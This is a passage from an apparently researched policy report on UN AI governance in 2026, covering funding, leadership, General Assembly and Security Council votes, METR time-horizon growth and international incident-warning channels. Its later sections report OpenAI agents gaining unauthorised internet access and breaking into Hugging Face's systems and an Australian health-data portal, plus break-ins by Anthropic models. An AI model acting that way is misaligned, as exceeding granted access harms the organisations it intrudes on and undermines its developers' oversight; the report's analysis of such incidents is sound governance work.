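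Larger funding announcements elsewhere are no substitute. In early 2025, a summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. Guterres warned in his report that several recent announcements lacked clearly identified funding sources. Even if the African fund covered all 54 of the continent's countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from it or from the other recent schemes.

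### What to buy first

The cheapest part of the plan, a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, already exists. It has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Governments nominate the centres, so the UN can connect existing expertise without paying to create it. But a country with no AI specialists has no centre to nominate. It can send people abroad for training, and will need money to employ them when they return.

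Shared computing costs more. If each of five regions bought 1,000 graphics processing units at $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $150 million. The regions would also have to pay for electricity, cooling and staff, and replace the chips within several years. According to Xinhua, participants in Bridgetown wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to share the cost of regional pools like these.

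The Panel's second brief supports spending more on data. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the Panel considers data the easiest investment to reuse but the least funded. A team can adapt an open model to a local language with rented computing and carefully chosen local texts. It can then use the same texts to test the next model, but the chips from the first project may be out of date by then. Donors may still prefer chips, partly because opening a data centre brings a minister publicity.

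Computer incident-response teams are probably a better first purchase than either. Before Bridgetown, Gill cited figures of 500 teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, which HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* attributes to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The ratio exaggerates the difference in protection, because a rich country may have separate teams for its banks, hospitals and universities. The low-income figure is more informative, because there are about 25 low-income countries, so roughly three quarters or more of them have no team in this count.

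If a basic team cost $1 million a year, nineteen new ones would cost $76 million over four years, about 2.5% of the fund's target. Donors would not have to wait for the fund. According to the World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026), the Bank has helped establish national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic, and upgrade Rwanda's. These teams could also receive warnings about AI agents, since an agent that breaks into a bank exploits many of the same weaknesses as a human hacker.

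### Would more money fix the forums?

In 2022 criminals attacked Costa Rica's public institutions with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The response across ten institutions cost roughly 14 times their combined cybersecurity spending the year before. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) takes the case from a report by the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental group.

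Costa Rica already had a national strategy, a responsible ministry and a response team, and auditors had identified the ministry that later failed. According to the report, the country lacked adequate funding, an operational plan and an enforceable duty to report incidents. More funding could have paid for writing the plan, but creating the duty would have required a law.

Some of the forums' problems are staffing failures. At an hour each, one UN official could answer all 1,500 submissions to the Dialogue in about 40 weeks, so that problem would be cheap to fix. Interpreters could help people who cannot follow a debate in English take part, and a fact-checker could have caught the conflicting job statistics in the Panel's first report.

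A larger budget would not let the Panel inspect an unreleased model or the Dialogue adopt a safety baseline, because governments decided not to give them those powers. A forum with more money and the same mandate might only hold more meetings, and people in Geneva already complained that there were too many.

Some coordination efforts can fail for lack of either resources or authority. Kenya's institute needs computing power to run a frontier model in a joint test, and it also needs the developer's permission if the model is unreleased. Civil society tracked the safety pledges companies made in Seoul, but nobody had the power to act on broken ones.

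Bodies with authority also need staff to exercise it. Cyprus requires an early warning of a cyber incident within six hours, but the Digital Cooperation Organisation cautioned that the deadline is of little use unless the people who receive the warning can respond.

This is a good reason to spend more of any new money on national testing bodies than on the forums. In his interview with Goldberg, Gill argued for investing in national evaluation capacity. A national parliament can give its testing body both a budget and a legal right to information from developers in its market, whereas the UN would need a treaty to get that right. The Dialogue still needs enough money for its staff to answer correspondence.

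### When to take company money

AI companies are the obvious donors because they have the money, they gain when more countries can use their products, and governments explicitly invited the private sector to support the Dialogue and the Panel. But a forum may hesitate to criticise a company that is a major donor. Publishing the gift lets outsiders look for favouritism, but the forum can still lose the money if it offends the donor.

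Even if the Panel refused company gifts, industry would still influence it through the research that companies fund. Oweke points out that industry funds much AI research, which favours commercial applications over studies of how AI affects society. This leaves the Panel less able to assess subjects that companies choose not to fund. Public money for independent studies would help fill those gaps.

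Even so, the Panel should decline company money. It is cheap to run, so refusing would cost governments little. If it needed $3 million a year and companies offered $1 million, governments would have to replace only that $1 million. Nobody could then claim that a developer had paid for a finding about its own models. The same reasoning applies to anyone who tests frontier models. Foundations could fill some of the gap, although several that are active in AI got their money from technology founders.

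The global fund is different because governments have promised it nothing, so a ban on company money might leave poor countries with no fund at all. The proposal includes some safeguards. Donors would sit on the steering committee alongside UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries, independent specialists would assess projects, and contributions and decisions would be public. Limiting any one company's share of the funding would also help, because the fund could then keep running if an offended donor left.

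Donated computing needs more care than donated cash. A cloud company that donates credits for its own service may keep a health ministry as a customer for years, because a records system built there will be expensive to move. In its 2026 report, the World Bank warned developing countries against deepening their dependence on a single supplier. The fund could accept cash from the same company and let the ministry choose where to spend it.

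## Leadership, mandates and political backing

A forum with enough money can still stall because it has no leader, its leaders lack the authority to act, or a powerful government refuses to cooperate. These problems need different remedies, though diplomats tend to call them all a lack of political will. The UN can replace a weak leader within months, while a wider mandate needs a new resolution or a treaty. A country whose government rejects the whole idea may not cooperate until voters replace that government.

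In late 2026 the UN's work on AI lacked settled leadership and united political backing. Secretary-General António Guterres was about to leave with no successor, member states disagreed about how central the UN should be, and the United States was voting against texts that gave the UN a larger role.

### Who runs the UN's AI work

No single official does. Three organisations share most of the staff work, while the Dialogue and the Panel have leaders of their own.

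| Part of the UN | Main work on AI | Who chooses its leader |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the technology envoy's office) | Coordinates the Panel's staff and handles the plan for a global fund | The Secretary-General |
| ITU | Technical standards, networks and the AI for Good summit | ITU member states |
| UNESCO | Ethics, education, science and culture | UNESCO member states |
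| The Dialogue | Yearly discussion and the co-chairs' summary | The President of the General Assembly, who names new co-chairs each time |
| The Panel | Assessing research | The Panel's own members |

In practice, the mandates overlap. A rule on labelling AI-generated pictures, for example, is a technical standard for the ITU, an ethical question for UNESCO, and a topic for the Dialogue if governments want to compare their laws. Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, can ask the two agencies to work together, but neither he nor the Secretary-General can give them orders, because each agency has its own founding treaty, budget and governing body.

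UNESCO and the ITU also have different relationships with the United States. The US announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, while an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has led the ITU since 2023. The choice of agency for a task can therefore determine whether American officials take part.

Changing co-chairs every year spreads influence over the Dialogue among more countries, but it also means that Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha are preparing the second meeting without having chaired the first. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for their consultations. This is sensible because the Panel's forty members serve until early 2029 and will outlast several pairs of co-chairs. The scientists cannot tell Williams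 and Cha which governments came close to agreeing in July, but the new co-chairs could ask their predecessors, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, who probably know.

### The search for a Secretary-General

Guterres's ten years in office end on 31 December 2026. To succeed him, a candidate needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. The General Assembly then makes the appointment. The Council held its tenth secret straw poll on 30 November. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report from 4 December, gives the results for the four best-known of the eight candidates.

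| Candidate | Background | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | Head of the UN's trade and development agency | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | Diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | Ambassador to the UN | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 7 | 8 | 3 |

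Of the four candidates for Secretary-General, only Grynspan had enough votes, and at least one permanent member opposed each of them. The report mentions AI only as one of the subjects that divide the permanent members, and doesn't cover what any candidate would do about it. The candidates' jobs are weak evidence of what they might do. Grossi runs an inspectorate, and some people want one for AI, but his inspectors get their authority from a treaty. Grynspan's agency works on development, so she knows the problems that the proposed fund is meant to address. Nusseibeh's government builds its own AI models, which a rival might hold against her, although a Secretary-General is not supposed to take instructions from their home government.

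The UN may start 2027 with a caretaker secretary-general. Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the UN Charter has no rule for a Security Council that fails to agree. Some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to fill in. According to UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres*, five new members, including Austria and Trinidad and Tobago, will join the Council on 1 January. They could change the vote totals, but the same countries will hold vetoes.

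### What a new leader can change

Guterres did much of his AI work on his own initiative, including proposing a global fund and a framework for managing AI risks. A successor with other interests could let these proposals lapse without a vote. One who cared more about AI could appoint a well-connected technology envoy, call presidents about the fund, or use Article 99 of the Charter, which lets a Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Security Council. The next Secretary-General will also propose a new list of scientists when the Panel's terms end.

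The Secretary-General cannot edit the Panel's findings, give the Dialogue the power to negotiate, or make governments fund either body. Member states set those terms, and only they can change them. The second Dialogue does not depend on who becomes the next Secretary-General, since its date is set and the President of the General Assembly has already appointed its co-chairs.

A vacancy would hurt the fund much more than the Dialogue. A caretaker can approve staff and rooms for a meeting in May, but will struggle to persuade a finance minister to promise $500 million to a fund that the next Secretary-General may drop.

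### Should the UN be the hub?

Supporters of a central role for the UN argue roughly as follows:

1. AI systems cross borders, so national rules leave gaps.
2. Every country lives with the effects, so every government should help decide how to fill the gaps.
3. Only the UN has every state as a member.
4. The UN should therefore be the hub to which other arrangements connect.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and developing countries firmly support the second. When governments created the Dialogue and the Panel in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

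During the vote on the Panel's members in February 2026, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that the UN should not dictate AI governance. She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, as Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reported. The concern is legitimate because the General Assembly gives one vote to every government, including those that use AI to watch their critics, and this does not give the people they rule an equal say. But the G7 is a poor remedy because it excludes democracies such as Ghana as well as dictatorships.

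The third step is formally true, but a government also needs staff and plane tickets to take part. Zambia abstained in the November committee vote because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. If that money does not arrive, countries that were already in the clubs could still do most of the talking in a forum open to everyone.

Brookings researchers disagree with the UN's supporters on the fourth step. They want the UN to convene governments and build capacity, but not to have authority over existing bodies, because they doubt that any single institution could keep up with the technology. The safety institutes already know how to run tests and the OECD already has an incident form, so requiring them to clear their work with a UN hub would delay it without adding expertise.

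The UN's defenders can answer that in a network without a centre, nobody is responsible for noticing who is left out. Their best evidence is the 118 countries that belonged to none of the earlier initiatives, because better links between those initiatives would not have helped those countries.

Much of this dispute is about what "hub" means. The UN's Dialogue is already a hub in the sense of a place where governments compare what other bodies are doing, and the Brookings view allows for that. "Hub" could also mean a body that can overrule the OECD or a national institute, but the UN has no such body, and its own advisers did not propose one.

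The critics' suspicion has some basis, though. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to "evaluate and verify" its risks, under a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Verification and oversight go well beyond convening and beyond what governments have authorised, so governments would have to agree to them first. WAM reported that he had also said at Bridgetown the day before that countries need not follow a one-size-fits-all model, so he was not asking for a world regulator.

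A workable compromise is to decide task by task whether leaving a government out would harm it. A country with no part in defining an "AI incident" may find that the definition ignores the harms its people suffer, so the UN is a good place to settle the definition. The same country loses little if it is absent when British and Japanese engineers check a scoring tool, provided they publish the method.

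### The Second Committee vote

In November 2026, the UN's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft resolution whose title expressed support for the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (72news.ru, 2026) reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and that its 13 points affirmed the UN's central role in global discussion of AI and the need to protect human rights whenever people use AI systems. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, called for wider access for developing countries and excluded military uses.

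The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets give 42. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same as for a text on dust storms that the committee approved in the same batch. Russia's UN mission dates the vote to 24 November and EconoTimes to the 25th.

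Governments gave quite different reasons for their votes:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Ireland most likely meant the review of the Global Digital Compact.
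- Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.
- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting the rules for it.
- Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates that the Panel and the Dialogue already had.

Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions and said that most delegations did not believe their arguments. The vote does not support that claim, because only 79 of the UN's 193 members, well under half, voted in favor. The resolution still passed because it needed only more votes for than against, and abstentions do not count. Even if all 79 votes had come from the Group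 of 77, 55 of its 134 members would not have voted for it.

Hostility to the subject cannot explain the split either, since even the United States had supported China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity building. By 2026 the United States had a different administration, and the sponsor was Russia, which was at war with Ukraine. A government that agreed with the whole draft might still have been reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success.

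### Why a vote against the draft was not a vote against the Panel

European governments had backed both UN bodies from the beginning. In August 2025 Denmark, speaking for the EU, said that their creation by consensus "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN remains relevant. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026. So at least 55 of the 57 governments that opposed the Russian draft in November had not voted against the appointments.

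They could support the two bodies and reject a text about them without contradiction, because the Dialogue and the Panel operate under the 2025 resolution and did not need another one to continue. But a new text could change how people read the old one. If the Assembly now affirms that the UN has the central role in discussing AI, a negotiator in the Compact review can argue that governments have already settled the point.

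The American vote is harder to distinguish from opposition to the bodies themselves. In February the United Nations recorded the United States' "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". That wording leaves room for a different panel, but nothing in the American position since then suggests much interest in one.

Russia's support for the UN also has limits. Russia and North Korea, both sponsors of the November draft, voted against a resolution on military AI in the Assembly's previous session, as did the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime". Russia, then, wants the UN to be central to civilian AI, where it has few leading companies to protect, but sees no need for further limits on military AI.

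The draft was due to go to the full General Assembly in December. The Assembly has the same 193 member states as the committee, so it would normally confirm the committee's result, although not always on time. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* reports that procedural disputes in the previous session forced the Assembly to postpone some of another committee's drafts.

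Adoption would bind nobody and would not alter the terms of the Dialogue. The vote matters more for the consultations Williams and Cha have to hold. They need "common understandings" from governments that have just put their differences on record, and this will be easier if they start with something neither side attacked, such as shared definitions.

### The United States and China in the Security Council

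The Security Council is the one UN body that can bind every member state. In 2004 it used that power on a comparable subject, ordering all governments to pass laws to keep terrorists from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could act because no permanent member objected.

France tried to bring frontier AI within the Security Council's remit on 23 September 2026, at the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. French officials argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in computer attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that on the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

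The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He accepted the dialogue but objected to what it might lead to. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, he said that the opposing view would help certain major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

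The American and Chinese positions each serve the country's own interests, though that does not make either argument wrong. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, and the leading country has little reason to accept common limits. China is behind in computing power and would gain from rules that spread technology more widely. But a general call for limits does not settle who would check them, and China's support for the UN will not be tested until someone asks to examine an unreleased Chinese model.

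The Council discussed AI again on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. Guterres said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility, but he did not name any. In the Second Committee, the United States opposed the Russian draft and China supported it, which was the clearest sign that neither country had changed its position since September.

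Even if they did agree, the Council would be an awkward place to govern AI because only 15 states sit on it and five have a permanent veto. France's approach could give the UN real power over frontier AI, but it would take decisions away from the governments the Dialogue was created to include. The Council is better suited to a narrow emergency, such as a model helping people make a biological weapon, than to the ordinary work of comparing rules.

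### Going ahead without a leading AI power

Other UN members can carry on without American approval. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could object to the Panel's members but could not stop other countries from appointing them. The Dialogue holds no votes, and the first one went ahead without much American involvement. Governments can also write definitions, train officials and publish evidence without American approval.

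The UN cannot bind an AI developer on its own, because a company's legal duties come from governments that have power over it. A General Assembly resolution creates no such duties, and a treaty can do so only in states that ratify it, most of which would then have to put it into national law. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, so the UN cannot make either of them hand over a model for testing unless the United States agrees. It would likewise need China's agreement to compel DeepSeek, and China's vote for a non-binding text placed no legal duties on Chinese developers.

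The ban on anti-personnel landmines shows how much a forum can achieve without the great powers. Governments concluded the treaty in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Successive American administrations nevertheless adopted much of the ban as national policy, which suggests a rule can influence a country that has not accepted it. But the United States relaxed its policy in 2020, tightened it again in 2022, and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, all without breaking any treaty obligation. A UN safety baseline might influence American developers just as unreliably.

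Governments that want something firmer can legally require anyone selling in their markets to meet the baseline, as Macron proposed for the principles of his own call.

Companies can also help a forum voluntarily. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Security Council in November that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to exploit a newly discovered weakness. Such cooperation gives a forum information it could not demand, but it lasts only as long as the company finds it useful and the US government does not object.

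## How forum timetables compare with frontier AI

Governing frontier AI involves several jobs with different deadlines, and a yearly meeting is too slow for only some of them. The second UN Dialogue will begin ten months after the first. That is too slow for responding to newly discovered software weaknesses, which attackers can exploit within a day, according to the Microsoft estimate given to the Security Council.

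### Four jobs and their deadlines

| Job | Deadline | Information | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn others about an incident | Hours or days | What happened, which model did it, who else is exposed | The developer's and the victim's records | A duty to report, and permission to send the report abroad |
| Decide whether to release a model | Days or weeks | Test results for that exact version | The unreleased model | Power to delay or restrict the release |
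| Update safety tests | Months | What the newest models can do, and which tests they have outgrown | Several models, and computing power to run them | Little, if the people who run the tests agree |
| Agree on shared principles | Years | Evidence that governments accept, and each government's position | A seat for every country | A mandate to negotiate |

No UN forum is equipped to pass on a warning. The Dialogue has nobody on duty between meetings, and the Panel studies published research. Officials in Brussels and California receive incident reports from developers but can't freely send them abroad.

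Only the developer has the information, access and authority to make release decisions, and others see an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. That is enough time for some testing, since a single evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from an American nonprofit that tests AI models. But the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and does not specify what officials should test for. It also puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, while NIST, whose centre already has testing agreements with five developers, only advises them.

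Test updates have a looser but still demanding deadline. METR adopted a larger set of tasks at the end of January 2026, and by 8 May, just over three months later, it had warned that the set could not reliably measure the most capable models. The national testing institutes have the staff and computing power to work at that pace. Their first three joint tests came three and five months apart, but sixteen months after the third, they had not published a fourth.

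The UN is best equipped for the slowest job because every country has a seat, the Panel supplies evidence, and governments will be able to negotiate in the consultations and then in the Compact review, which should come by August 2028. The Dialogue's future is less certain. The resolution sets no end date, but participants in the Brookings discussion understood the Dialogue's mandate to cover only one more meeting.

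### How much could AI change between the two Dialogues?

The most common measure of this is METR's "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance falls to one half.

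A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than the person would. Those odds are an average across tasks, so its chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of about that length, METR found that one model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

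If the horizon doubles every *D* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*). The Dialogues are about ten months apart, so a doubling time of four months means 2.5 doublings and growth of about 5.7 times. The answer depends heavily on which doubling time one believes:

| Doubling time | Models it describes | Growth in ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.7 times |
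| 188 days | The whole series since 2019 | 3.1 times |
| 129 days | Since 2023 | 5.1 times |
| 4 months | The fast end of the UN Panel's range | 5.7 times |
| 3.5 months | Recent models | 7.2 times |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 10.7 times |

The seven-month figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which said progress might already have sped up. The figures of 188 and 129 days come from Poleg, who charts METR's results file, and the 3.5-month figure comes from a forum post on a later update, *METR Time Horizons*. METR published the 89-day figure, the fastest estimate in the table, in January 2026, before it corrected an error in its method that March.

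Suppose the best model in July 2026 could handle tasks that take a person 16 hours. By May 2027, growth by a factor of 2.7 would raise that to a little over a 40-hour working week, a factor of 5.7 to more than two weeks, and a factor of 10.7 to more than four. A delegate who prepared for New York by reading the notes from Geneva would be out of date in every case, but a tool that can do a week's work might need quite different rules from one that can do a month's work.

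Nobody can yet check which of these is happening. As of September 2026, the last model METR had added to its chart was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of 16 hours or more. When METR added it in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to time with real people, and for some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates. It also lacks the capacity to test every model, and in September it listed three recent models for which it had no time horizon, including GPT-5.5.

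A long time horizon does not make a model dangerous. A model that can do the equivalent of a working week on a software problem could repair a hospital's network or attack it, depending on who is using it, what its developer trained it to do, and which safeguards are switched on. METR also measures horizons on tasks with clear instructions and results that software can mark, and agents do worse on messier work. The horizon is useful for deciding how often to revisit a rule, but it is a poor guide to what the rule should be.

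With those cautions, the mismatch with AI progress is greatest for the Compact review, which will take place between 15 and 25 months after the first Dialogue if Oweke's dates are right. At four months per doubling, the horizon would grow between 13 and 76 times by then. The higher figure is not a safe basis for a forecast, since no one knows whether the trend will last that long, but it is a good reason to keep model-specific requirements out of whatever governments agree at the review.

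### The Hugging Face incident beside the UN calendar

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the first Dialogue ended.

| Date | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent getting internet access it should not have | About 45 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an internal security incident after an outage | 6 before |
| 6–7 July | First UN Dialogue, Geneva | 5 and 4 before |
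| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and widen their access the next day | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish their reports | 46 |
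| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief | 72 |
| By 22 September | The Dialogue's co-chairs publish their summary | 73 |
| 3 May 2027 | Second UN Dialogue, New York | 296 |

Most of the company's dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By those dates, OpenAI's security staff were dealing with damage its agents had caused while delegates in Geneva were discussing safe and trustworthy AI. No government at the Dialogue could have known this, and the staff did not understand what they were seeing. Those who handled the July outage did not know that what their colleagues had seen in May was significant, so they made repairs and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

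A faster UN alone would not have prevented the first delay, which was also the longest before the attack, because it happened inside a single company. Even a UN office open day and night would have received no call in June, because nobody at OpenAI who understood the problem was in a position to make one.

The delay after the attack was in identifying the developer. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that even the model behind the agents was unknown. OpenAI had the missing information but did not realise it until one of its own security alerts went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public statement. During those three days, a government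 that wanted the developer to shut something down would not have known which company to contact.

So a warning system has to let developers warn possible victims and let victims alert developers. Most of governments' reporting duties for frontier AI require the developer to report to a regulator, and they would not have applied until OpenAI knew it had something to report.

The UN's later contributions were reasonable given their purposes. The Panel published 26 days after the investigators and used the extra time to set the incident in the context of wider research. The co-chairs' summary covered a meeting that had ended before the attack. The Dialogue cannot discuss the incident until May, when the model responsible may be two or three generations old.

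### Who would have warned Australia?

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both companies with US offices, and they could telephone each other. The Australian Medicare case is a harder test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for health data. The country's prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September.

If OpenAI's staff had found the breach first, California's law might not have required a report, and the state's emergency office has no stated power to alert a foreign government. European officials could have asked questions about risks in Europe. The Dialogue was not in session, and although Australia belongs to the network of testing institutes, the members set it up to compare tests, not to raise alarms.

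Suppose Australian officials had found it first. Their privacy law requires an agency to report a serious breach of personal data, which doesn't help if the agency hasn't noticed the breach or if the data are only statistics. Like Hugging Face, they would also have known about an intruder without knowing whose it was.

Either way, a prompt warning depended on the company's goodwill and on Australia's own security staff. Judging how well that worked would require knowing when OpenAI first had evidence of the breach, when it told the Australian government, and when either of them warned other countries with similar portals. No international rule requires anyone to record or publish those dates.

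Australia is also close to the best case, because it is a rich American ally with a capable cyber agency that a company would know how to reach. If the same agent had entered a health ministry's system in one of the low-income countries without a computer incident-response team, the company might have had no one to contact.

### Faster channels

Several arrangements outside the UN can act in days or weeks. In the table, "access" means what the people involved can see of a developer's models and records.

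| Channel | Speed | Membership | Access | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Hours or days, once managers decide | One company | Complete | None; the company decides when to resume |
| Outside evaluators | One to two weeks for a test; 46 days for the July investigation | Developers that invite them | Whatever the developer allows | None, though they can publish |
| White House accord | Depends on each company's auditor | Six American companies | Auditors and company boards | None in law |
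| EU powers over general-purpose models | Days for serious incident reports under a voluntary code; probably months for an investigation | Developers that sell in the EU | Documents on demand, and the model if needed | Fines, and orders to restrict or recall a model |
| US–China incident channel | Meant to be prompt | Two governments | Whatever each government learns and chooses to pass on | None |

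**Company pauses** are the quickest response. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs. Axios reported the two-week pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused again, more broadly, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they were more than symbolic. But OpenAI's second pause came within weeks of its first, which suggests that the first round of repairs was not enough. A pause also binds only the company that makes it, and OpenAI itself expects other developers' models,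 including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

Outside evaluators can check whether a pause has fixed anything. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, independently investigated how the agents behaved in July and published on the same day as OpenAI. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. This would be an improvement on testing just before release. A 30-day review of finished products would have missed the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

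President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding. An auditor with good access could catch the kind of failure OpenAI had in June, when one team did not know what another had seen. But the accord gives foreign governments nothing directly, and no Chinese or European developer has signed it.

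The EU has the only channel in the table with legal force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold for computing power used in training.

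These powers apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, which developers can do without the Commission's prior approval. They probably do not cover a research model that stays inside an American laboratory, even if its agents get out. The AI Office could question OpenAI closely about the released models that played a smaller part in the July incident, but its clearest powers do not cover the main model involved.

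### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced their channel after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", while China's State Council said it was for "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. The Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

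By late November the US and China had agreed on the channel, but there was no public sign that it was working. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, mentioned it only as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the broader AI dialogue the two countries had announced alongside the channel, and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

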